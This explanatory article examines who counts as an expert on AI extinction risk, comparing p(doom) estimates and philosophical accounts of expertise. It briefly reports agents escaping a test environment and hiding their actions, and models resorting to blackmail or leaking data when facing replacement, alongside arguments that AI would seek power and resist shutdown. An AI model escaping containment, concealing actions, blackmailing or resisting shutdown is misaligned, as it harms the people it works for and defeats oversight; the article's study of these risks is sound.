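# Who counts as an expert on the risk of human extinction from AI

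## The risk of extinction from AI and the people who estimate it

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans. Estimates usually cover a specific period, such as the next decade or this century. For years, the subject was discussed mainly by a small group of researchers and philosophers. It became widely known in 2023, when some of the scientists whose work had made modern AI possible began to warn about it. Published estimates now range from zero to near certainty. Because they differ so widely, much of the public debate is about whether the people making them know enough to be believed.

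### What the claim is

Most of today's AI uses machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs acquire abilities from data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. A machine-learning researcher designs, trains or studies such systems. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict very large quantities of text and other data. Developers then refine the model in post-training, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to guide, finds that improvements increasingly come from this stage. Developers reward some behaviour, discourage other behaviour and test the result, but they never write the system's aims into it line by line.

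An AI system could pursue something its makers did not intend. AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work is on alignment, the attempt to give a system the aims people meant it to have.

The argument about extinction mostly concerns systems stronger than today's, especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If developers build a superintelligence whose aims differ from what people intended, and people cannot stop it, then whether anyone survives depends on what those aims require. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies current AI, gave the example in September 2026 of a system whose task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that Hinton thinks a moderately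 intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would work out that the people who set the task wanted a better world to live in. But a system can understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton complains that present systems care mainly about whatever goal they are given. A system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to take control, because both help it achieve that goal. AI could therefore cause extinction without malice, though malicious people could also use it to do harm. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure among the paths to catastrophe that researchers fear.

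In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems, which then do more of it. If this process ran fast, people would have less time to notice and correct faults. Bengio and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as one of several plausible paths for AI up to 2030, along with a slowdown and progress at the present pace.

### What the published figures measure

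An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control or prospects. For example, people might survive for thousands of years under AI systems, or under a dictatorship armed with them, that they could never remove. Someone could therefore consistently think a permanent loss of control likely and extinction unlikely. Grey and Segerie's textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes extinction and other existential catastrophes from "catastrophic" harm, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves recovery possible.

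In conversation, researchers tend to refer to these outcomes together as p(doom), the probability of doom. Grey and Segerie's September 2025 list of p(doom) estimates ranges from 0%, given by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.9%, given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety. They add that individual answers to a 2023 survey of AI researchers covered almost the same range. The estimates below come from their list and from Axios.

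| Who | Figure | When | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, deep-learning pioneer | under 0.01% | 2024 | AI wiping out humanity |
| Evan Hubinger, head of Alignment Science at the AI company Anthropic | over 10% | September 2026 | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, deep-learning pioneer | 10–20% | 2024, repeated October 2026 | Extinction within the coming decades |
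| Yoshua Bengio, deep-learning pioneer | 20% | July 2023 | A catastrophic outcome, including one that people bring about with AI |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 46% | April 2023 | Humanity's future irreversibly spoiled within ten years of building powerful AI |

The second column alone isn't enough to rank these people by pessimism. Amodei's 25% is for an outcome that isn't defined as involving any deaths. Christiano's 46% covers a period that begins only when somebody builds powerful AI, and it includes futures in which many people survive. His separate estimate of the chance that most people die in that period was about 20%.

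A condition like this can by itself produce a large gap between estimates. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 50% if superintelligence arrives, and the chance of its arriving within ten years at 20%. The researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction from superintelligence within ten years is then at most 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. A journalist could truthfully report either the 50% or the 10%. Definitions matter as much. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the building of more powerful AI, cites a study in which domain experts put existential risk from AI at 3% and the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12%.

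Some of the figures are also old. Christiano's 46% predates most of the systems now in use. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This statement is more urgent than the earlier one, but it includes no number and concerns loss of control, so it cannot simply replace the 46%.

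Even after these corrections, a real disagreement remains. LeCun and Hinton were both talking about the end of humanity, and the lower end of Hinton's range is at least a thousand times LeCun's figure.

### Who gives the estimates

The best-known people in this debate are the pioneers of deep learning, which is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Laboratory staff and executives have inside knowledge of the newest systems, and some, such as Hubinger and Amodei, say publicly that their industry's product could lead to disaster. AI safety researchers work in these laboratories and in universities, government institutes and nonprofit organisations. Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, joined the company's board in September 2026, so he belongs to two of these groups.

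Generalist forecasters claim no special knowledge of AI, but the most accurate, called superforecasters, have a measured record of unusually good predictions in forecasting tournaments on many subjects. Philosophers, economists, lawyers, physicists and others have also joined the debate, on both sides. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for example, dismissed the prospect of extinction by 2030 in Marcus (2026), *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Someone can reject extinction within about four years and still worry a good deal about the rest of the century.

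Many of these people first appeared together on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In their announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers noted that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but none from Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist.

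The sentence contains no probability or date. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign it, which helps to explain the length of the list and limits what anyone can infer from it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) placed the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", a stronger claim than the comparison of priorities that the signatories had endorsed.

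The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* lists each signatory under one of two labels, "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei are listed as AI scientists, though both are chief executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, are listed as other notable figures. So is Martin Hellman, who shared the 2015 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for work on public-key cryptography. The second label also covers a climate scientist and a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, who presumably know more than most programmers about threats to large numbers of people. The labels separate people by whether they do AI research, so they do not identify the signatories who had studied how AI could cause extinction. Some of these, such as the Center's own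 director, Dan Hendrycks, are simply listed as AI scientists.

### Three laureates

Distinction in AI research is not enough to settle who counts as an expert on the risk of extinction from AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, but they disagree about that risk.

Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to Daniel (2023), in *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat*. That year he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 10%, and in 2024 he gave a range of 10–20%. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of a book by the AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes Hinton in 2024 as personally putting the risk at "more than 50 percent". His public figure is lower because he makes allowance for colleagues who worry less. The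 most quoted number in the debate therefore partly reflects other people's judgments, and anyone who averages it with their estimates counts some of those judgments twice. Hinton once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may be ten or fewer years away, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

Bengio's outlook has fluctuated more. When he gave his 20% estimate in July 2023, he felt "desperate", by his own account. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that his optimism had risen "by a big margin", because his research had persuaded him that people can build AI that answers questions truthfully and has no goals of its own, hidden or otherwise. By September he was warning that humanity is "losing control" of AI, with humanity's destruction as "one extreme" among the possible results, in RTL Today's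 *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In November CBS News quoted him in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. These statements are consistent, since a remedy may exist while most companies build something else. But his 2023 estimate alone does not show what he thinks now.

LeCun's view has hardly changed. In 2024 he called extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, and in an October 2026 interview he said he was not worried about it "at all" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

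The three have the same facts. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that take actions on their own, broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton cites the episode as a warning, since agents ordered to exploit a software flaw learned to collaborate and to hide what they were doing. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". The two men's descriptions of the agents are similar, because Hinton worries that a system will do whatever serves its goal. They disagree about whether engineers will manage to contain such systems once the systems are much more capable than the engineers, and their Turing Awards were not for answering that question.

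In his 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asks how colleagues who are generally rational and share humanist values can disagree so strongly. The laureates split two to one, but three people are a very small sample, and the split would look different if one of them changed his mind.

### Why expertise is in dispute here

Human extinction has never happened, so no one can estimate its probability from past cases, as insurers do for house fires. If it did happen, no one would be left to check the forecasts. Grey and Segerie note that estimators also have no standard method. Each combines personal guesses about how fast AI will advance, how hard alignment is and how well governments will respond.

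Hinton concedes much of this. In the September interview that 凤凰网 reported, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate but said nobody really knows how to estimate the risk, because people have never before faced a technology that might soon be more intelligent than they are. He also said an estimate of only 1% would be silly. It is hard to hold firmly both that nobody knows how to estimate the risk and that 1% is too low. If nobody knows, the case against 1% has to rest on argument, and Hinton's authority adds little to it.

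Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, objected that Hinton's estimate of 10–20% rests on neither science nor research, and that it does not become scientific because a scientist states it. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, much as one would tell a passenger that a car had a 10% chance of overturning. 凤凰网 reported the exchange in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). Huang is right that no body of data yields 10–20%, but none yields zero either, so his objection applies equally to anyone who reassures the public with a number.

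Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. In an October 2025 interview cited in Futurism's *Final Destination*, Bengio responds to the lack of an established probability by saying that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is unacceptable. Many people would agree, but a computer scientist has no more authority than anyone else on how much risk a society should accept, and in return for what.

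## What makes someone an expert on a question

Whether someone is an expert depends on the question. Bengio is an expert on how neural networks learn, but not on how much risk a society should accept. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018) therefore defines a field as a set of questions. Experts in a field have enough relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. They can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, though many of his views were mistaken. Experts may also have no firm answer if the question is still open.

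The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, ties expertise more closely to truth. In his strong sense, an expert has a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the methods to apply them to new questions. *What do experts know* objects that holding more true beliefs than most people is not enough, because a student who has taken one chemistry course could qualify. Goldman had partly met this objection by also requiring a "substantial body of truths", though he admits the threshold is vague.

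A bigger difficulty is that an expert in the strong sense must be largely right about a subject's main questions, so two people with strongly opposed views on them cannot both qualify. Nobody yet knows which of Hinton and LeCun, if either, is an expert on extinction by this standard. Goldman also allows a weak sense, which covers people who thoroughly know the existing evidence and other researchers' views, whatever they conclude. Until a dispute is settled, people can apply only the weak sense and Ballantyne's definition.

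People easily mistake fame for expertise. Goldman calls someone a "reputational expert" if many people believe they are an expert, rightly or not. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), policy leaders have often deferred to an "AI expert community" of computer scientists, technology leaders and think-tank researchers. Membership of that community depends on reputation and doesn't show that a person has studied how AI could kill everyone.

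Credentials and general knowledge of the field are better signs of expertise, but still imperfect. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Collins and Evans point out that the few scientists at the centre of a controversy usually have the same qualifications as their colleagues outside it. The difference is that those at the centre have done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theory.

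Intelligence does not make up for a lack of knowledge either. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which school pupils and professional historians interpreted conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, in the American Revolution. The historians did better than the pupils, and the specialists in American history did better than the other historians. General training helped, but it did not replace knowledge of the subject.

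### What it means for testimony to count

Testimony is a statement taken as evidence because of who makes it, apart from any argument given for it. A person's warning is evidence of danger only if they would be more likely to give it when the danger is serious than when it is not. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the warning if the danger is serious by its probability if the danger is not.

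Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is serious. A witness would warn with probability 0.8 if it is serious and 0.4 if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 2. The rule for updating is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The warning doubles the odds to 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger is serious in 50. The witness warns in 40 of those 50, and in 380 of the 950 where the danger is not serious. So 40 of the 420 warnings, about 9.5%, are correct.

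Suppose another witness would warn with probability 0.8 in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener should stay at 5%, however knowledgeable and sincere the witness is. The same is true of someone who would reassure the public in either case.

If a witness's warnings deserve attention, so does the witness's reassurance. The first witness has a 0.2 probability of not warning if the danger is serious and 0.6 if it is not. Since the ratio is one third, hearing no warning would lower the listener's estimate of the probability of serious danger from 5% to about 1.7%.

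These numbers are invented, and nobody can look up the real ones for Hinton or LeCun, so a listener has to estimate them from what is known about the witness. A likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't count against a witness's arguments, which the listener can still judge on their merits.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman asks how a layperson, without becoming an expert, could be justified in trusting one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson could use.

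A layperson usually can't check the technical premises of an expert's argument, but can follow a debate between experts. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, a reasonable explanation is that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that an expert has practice in debating.

Other experts' agreement adds weight only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once a listener has heard the guru, a follower's agreement provides no further evidence, because the follower would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru only 80% of the time, if that rate doesn't depend on whether the guru is right. A second expert's agreement does add evidence if they ran a separate experiment, or checked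 the first expert's reasoning closely enough that they might have found an error. Someone who signed the 2023 statement on extinction only because Hinton had signed it therefore adds no evidence beyond Hinton's signature.

**Credentials.** Degrees, posts and prizes show that other experts judged a person competent. They are a form of agreement, so they have the same weakness.

An expert's interests can bias their conclusions. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias is harder for an outsider to detect when a whole research community shares it.

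**Track record.** Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of the five. Only a specialist can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Similarly, an owner who could not have repaired an air-conditioning system can tell whether it now works. Nobody can build a track record on human extinction, so the record has to come from predictions about other things.

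Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that applying Goldman's tests requires expertise that laypeople lack. A well-prepared lobbyist can out-argue a real scientist. Scientists rely on one another all the time, and only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. People who deny climate change have had distinguished scientists on their side, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and they accuse mainstream researchers of chasing grants. Levy also argues that disputes tend not to last where track records are clear. He concludes that people mostly use the tests to extend their existing trust to new sources.

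Goldman had conceded that his tests are not an algorithm, and Levy grants that they filter out some bad testimony. Their disagreement is smaller if the aim is to decide how much weight to give an expert's testimony rather than which expert to believe. A reader who learns that a drug company paid for a favourable study can discount its conclusion somewhat without knowing any pharmacology. But Levy's objection is strong when the two sides look alike to an outsider, as Hinton and LeCun do. Both have won the Turing Award and can argue their case, and neither has a track record on extinction.

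### Expertise without certificates

In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that local farmers knew a great deal about how sheep and rainwater behaved on those hills, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans regard the farmers as experts without certification. They reject the phrase "lay expertise", which commentators often apply to the case, as a contradiction.

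The farmers and the scientists each had contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialism, but in different specialisms. The missing kind was interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a specialism competently with its members without being able to do its work. If the scientists had acquired enough of it to learn from the farmers, the two groups could have combined what they knew.

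Collins developed interactional expertise himself. After years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he could join in their technical conversations, though he was not a physicist. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) also put forward a bolder hypothesis, that someone who has only ever talked with the practitioners of a specialism could in principle become indistinguishable from them in any test that uses language alone. The first evidence for it was the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth but fluent in spoken language. Collins and Evans concede that the account is not a reliable source, because Sacks had a different purpose. They did not really believe the hypothesis when they began testing it on blind people, and were surprised when it survived. They still call it a conjecture, and they now think it needs modifying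 to allow for the effects of some congenital conditions.

If the hypothesis is even roughly right, a philosopher or a self-taught writer could learn to judge technical claims about AI through long immersion in the field, without ever training a model. When other scholars proposed loosening the concept so that ordinary citizens could use it to join technical debates, Collins and Evans objected to an "interactional expertise lite". A person needs independent grounds for claiming to be an interactional expert.

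Some critics think trying to identify experts is a mistake, because nobody can tell who the experts were until a controversy is over. Collins and Evans reply that governments must choose advisers and act before then. This reply is hard to reject in the case of extinction, since waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of seeking advice.

Someone also has to decide which specialisms are relevant. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) note in *Expertise revisited II* that the scientists in Cumbria left out the farmers by framing the problem as one of radioactive isotopes and soils. Describing it as sheep farming on radioactive pastures would have included them. The three sociologists admit that neither the public nor the experts can be relied on to get this right. They recommend a group of specialists and suitably informed social scientists, which would give their own profession a role in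 the decision.

Who counts as an expert on AI risk also depends on how the question is described. Machine-learning researchers are the experts on how neural networks behave, but whether people could keep control of something more intelligent than themselves is also a question for experts in other fields. Nobody has contributory expertise in human extinction itself, because nobody has practical experience of it.

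### Epistemic trespassing

Ballantyne uses the term "epistemic trespassing" for when an expert in one field passes judgment on a question in another field where they lack the relevant evidence or skills. His first example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found it was wrong.

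Pauling crossed an obvious boundary, but Ballantyne is more interested in questions that need evidence or skills from several fields, which he calls "hybridized". One of his examples is what caused the mass extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A specialist who answers such a question using only the evidence and skills of one field is trespassing on the others. Whether AI will cause human extinction is also a hybridized question, because the answer depends both on how AI systems behave and on what people and governments do about them. Every specialist who confidently answers the whole question is therefore trespassing, including those who say there is nothing to fear.

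Experts who judge questions outside their own field, whom Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassers, may defend themselves by claiming that the other field contains nothing relevant, that their own evidence already settles the question, or that their skills carry over. He thinks each defence can succeed but rarely does. People who regard AI safety research as a pseudoscience are using the first defence, and Ballantyne uses it himself against astrology. But he adds that outsiders need good reason to call a field worthless, and that finding one usually takes considerable effort.

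He advises trespassers to learn the other field or become less confident. They may still investigate the question or make conditional claims. For example, an economist could say what would happen if AI systems did all work better than people, and leave others to judge whether they will. Trespassers can also work with colleagues from the other field who test their answers. Levy and Varley are more lenient in one respect. In *Mind the guardrails*, they hold that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but add that a justified trespasser must know whom to defer to, and how.

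Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects to Ballantyne by asking who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. The objection has force in AI. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy, whose own estimate of doom is 99.9%, uses the label "Wrong Experts" for sceptics who are established AI researchers but not experts in AI safety. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) applies Ballantyne's concept of epistemic trespassing to the same people and suggests that AI safety experts should evaluate these researchers' judgments. If most people enter AI safety because they already think the danger is serious, that would favour the view that it is.

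Ballantyne's definition is a partial answer, because it bases expertise on evidence and skills rather than profession. By that standard, AI safety researchers who make confident claims about neural networks without understanding them are also trespassing, meaning that they are judging questions outside their expertise.

### Krueger's charge

David Krueger writes in *Facing ai extinction* that, in his experience, fellow AI researchers who called outsiders ignorant about extinction risk often did not know the arguments themselves. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist being shut down, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were cultural and historical. Earlier waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, and most researchers had stopped asking what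 would happen if they succeeded. When outsiders raised the subject again, researchers were too quick to dismiss their worries as science fiction.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine-learning experience or training how well they knew various concepts. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running, or knew only the name. The same was true of 33% for the alignment problem. The people least worried about catastrophe tended to know these concepts least.

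The survey also supports the opposite complaint. The AI safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning, especially its harder concepts.

All this evidence is weak. Field emailed 1,090 people and only about a tenth replied. At most about ten of the respondents were AI safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. A person can also understand an argument without knowing its technical name. Worry could lead to knowledge, rather than the reverse, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

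If Krueger is right, the old dismissals deserve little weight as testimony, though the researchers' ignorance would not make the arguments correct. Researchers who had not looked at the arguments would probably have dismissed them whether they were good or bad, so the likelihood ratio of their dismissals would be near 1.

### Four hard cases

Hinton has contributory expertise in neural networks, which bears directly on whether a network could acquire aims that nobody gave it. He did not specialise in risk, and he is a trespasser on the question of how governments or companies would respond to a dangerous system. He worked on neural networks for decades before he began warning the public in 2023, so he evidently would not have warned whatever happened, and this makes him a more credible witness. But LeCun, who thinks the risk is low, has the same kind of expertise. A listener who raises their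 estimate of the risk because of Hinton's knowledge of neural networks has to lower it again because of LeCun's, unless they have some other reason to give one more weight than the other.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree but has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades. Lacking a degree is a poor reason to dismiss him, as the Cumbrian farmers show. He knows the arguments and helped develop many of them, so he is an expert in Goldman's weak sense. He also came up with coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. It is the most specialised AI safety concept in Field's survey.

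But the farmers could constantly correct their beliefs by seeing what happened to their sheep. Yudkowsky can't yet test his theories about superintelligence this way, because nobody has built one. He also does not build the systems he writes about. As a young man he wanted to hasten superintelligence and later changed his mind, which gives his view some credibility, but he has been warning for so long that listeners learn very little from one more warning. His case therefore has to rest mainly on his arguments, which others can examine without trusting him.

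A new engineer at an AI laboratory may have worked on the subject for only a few months, but has seen systems that the public has not. Goldman compares choosing between experts with choosing between eyewitnesses, whom a juror can check by asking whether they were present and could see. By this test, the engineer may be an excellent witness to what a model did last week. But a job at the laboratory doesn't guarantee that the engineer has studied whether such behaviour will lead to human extinction. Listeners should judge the engineer's observations separately from any predictions about extinction, even when both appear in one sentence.

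A philosopher of risk knows how to reason about rare disasters and what would justify ignoring one. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that dismissed worries about extinction from AI. Price argues that when so much is at stake, the case for dismissing a concern has to meet an exceedingly high standard. So people who reassure the public need stronger evidence than people who ask for precautions.

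Price's argument is about how certain people should be before they ignore a danger. It does not include a probability that the danger is real, which a philosopher needs other fields to estimate. Even long study of AI risk does not prove that someone is good at estimating it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which consulted 272 specialists, lists as its first limitation that these specialists are not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions.

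## The comparison with an air-conditioning technician asked about climate change

Someone who wants to dismiss an AI researcher's warning about extinction can compare the researcher to an air-conditioning technician asked about climate change. The technician knows how to cool a building, but few people would ask one how warm the planet will be in 2100. As an argument, the comparison has three premises:

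1. An air conditioner obeys some of the same physics as the climate.
2. Skill with air conditioners gives a technician no special knowledge of the global climate.
3. An AI researcher's skill is related to human extinction in the same way as the technician's skill is related to the climate.

If all three are true, a researcher's opinion about extinction has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's mind. This is a harsher criticism than epistemic trespassing, because a trespasser may still have some of the relevant evidence.

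### The case for the comparison

The best reason to accept the comparison is that building a thing is different from predicting its effects. The engineers who developed the car engine understood combustion, but they could not use that knowledge to predict how far suburbs would spread. Similarly, someone can be very good at training neural networks without knowing how armies, hospitals and governments would cope with a hostile AI system.

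In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball notes that people cite Hinton's Nobel Prize as a reason to believe him about extinction, though his claims about AI and consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. Marcus sees little reason to think staff at AI companies have broad expertise in "how the world works". He adds that people who predict doom imagine a war between humans and machines but know nothing about war. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich doubts that most researchers who answer surveys on the subject do a careful risk analysis.

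AI researchers sometimes make a similar argument about themselves. After Amodei estimated that AI could affect up to half of entry-level jobs in fields such as law and finance within one to five years, LeCun wrote, "Don't listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic", according to Capacity. In another post, LeCun (2026) said that Hinton understood the labour market even less than Amodei did, and recommended economists such as Daron Acemoglu and David Autor.

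This is good advice about jobs, because economists have studied how earlier technologies affected employment. It is harder to follow on extinction, because LeCun could not have supplied a similar list.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true. An air conditioner's refrigerant absorbs heat when it evaporates indoors and releases it when it condenses outdoors. Water moves heat through the atmosphere in the same way when it evaporates from the sea and condenses into clouds.

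The second premise is nearly true. A technician's training does not cover ocean currents or ice sheets, but technicians know some things that climate scientists need, so they deserve a hearing on part of the question. Many refrigerants are powerful greenhouse gases. R-410A, which is common in home air conditioners, causes about 2,000 times as much warming over a century as the same mass of carbon dioxide. A technician who has seen hundreds of old units has good evidence of how often they leak. The University of Wollongong's *Spare a thought for air-conditioning repair people* points out that these workers also help to limit climate change by installing more efficient appliances.

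Long experience does not guarantee that someone understands the device itself. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Manometer Readings*, Jesse Smith describes a senior technician who insisted that a new furnace "just knows" how much air a competing brand's 20-year-old air conditioner requires. Smith had taken a pressure reading and was less certain. AI researchers can also be wrong about their own systems, which they train without fully understanding what happens inside them.

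The third premise is the weakest. Air conditioners are a fairly minor cause of climate change, and technicians do not study how greenhouse gases warm the planet. But AI systems are the supposed source of the extinction danger, and AI researchers study them directly.

In June 2025, for example, Anthropic reported tests of 16 AI models in simulated companies. When the models had conflicting goals or faced replacement, some resorted to blackmail or disclosed confidential information. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, notes that the experimenters had deliberately restricted the harmless alternatives. The tests therefore do not show how often models would behave this way in ordinary use, much less how likely they are to kill everyone. But they do provide evidence about one step in the argument for extinction, whether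 AI systems will act against the people they work for, while air-conditioning technicians do no comparable experiments on the climate.

An engineer who designs coal-fired power stations would make a fairer comparison. The engineer can say how much carbon dioxide a station will emit, a figure that any climate forecast needs. But the engineer's training does not cover how much warming the gas will cause, or how many people the warming will harm.

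The technician's low status also makes the comparison more persuasive than it should be. The same objection applies to a professor of thermodynamics who has never studied the climate, but hardly anyone would feel insulted by being compared to one.

### The missing science

People can safely ignore a technician's opinion about the climate because they can ask climate scientists. Research groups around the world run the same scenarios through their own models and put the results in a shared archive, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Anyone can compare the models with one another and with measured temperatures.

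Climate scientists still disagree about climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5 °C. RealClimate (2024) predicted that models improved with machine learning would show much the same spread as other models. But the range is limited, and researchers can trace much of it to specific causes, such as how each model represents clouds.

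Nobody has a shared model of extinction from AI, or measurements of a superintelligence, that could narrow the range of estimates. Warnings about AI and warnings about climate change therefore rest on very different amounts of evidence, although President Trump likened AI warnings to the "Global Warming Scam" in posts that Sinclair (2026) quotes in *Good News! AI Dangers are a Hoax, Like Climate Change!*.

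Some people outside AI research have started to study parts of the question. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could use nuclear war, pathogens or climate change to kill every human being. They did not consider whether it would try. The scientist reported in Scientific American that causing extinction would be very hard but not completely impossible. The work is useful, but one study by three people is far from a mature science.

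The lack of a mature science of AI extinction risk is a reason to be less confident in everyone's estimates, including those of AI researchers. Having nobody better to ask doesn't justify deferring to them, since air-conditioning technicians would still know nothing about ice sheets if climate science did not exist. Whether AI researchers deserve a hearing depends on what they know about AI systems.

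### Chemists and the ozone layer

The history of refrigerants is a closer comparison. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators. Earlier refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were poisonous. CFCs weren't poisonous or flammable and hardly reacted with anything, so they seemed ideal. Midgley died in 1944 without learning that this stability would let them reach the stratosphere intact, where they destroy ozone. His case supports the distinction between building a thing and predicting its effects.

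The warning came in 1974 from two other chemists, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina of the University of California, Irvine. Neither had trained as an atmospheric scientist. They asked what happened to CFCs after release and found no natural process that would remove them from the lower atmosphere. Higher up, ultraviolet light would break the molecules apart and free chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer shields life from much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but within a few years instruments on balloons had detected chlorine monoxide, a product of the predicted reactions, in the stratosphere.

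Rowland and Molina were experts on the chemistry, the central step in their argument. They had to rely on medical researchers for estimates of how many more people would get skin cancer, and they had no special knowledge of how quickly industry could replace CFCs.

Even the chemistry was incomplete, although the warning about CFCs was correct. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. The next year, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that about a third of the springtime ozone above their station had disappeared. No one had predicted this hole, because the models left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds.

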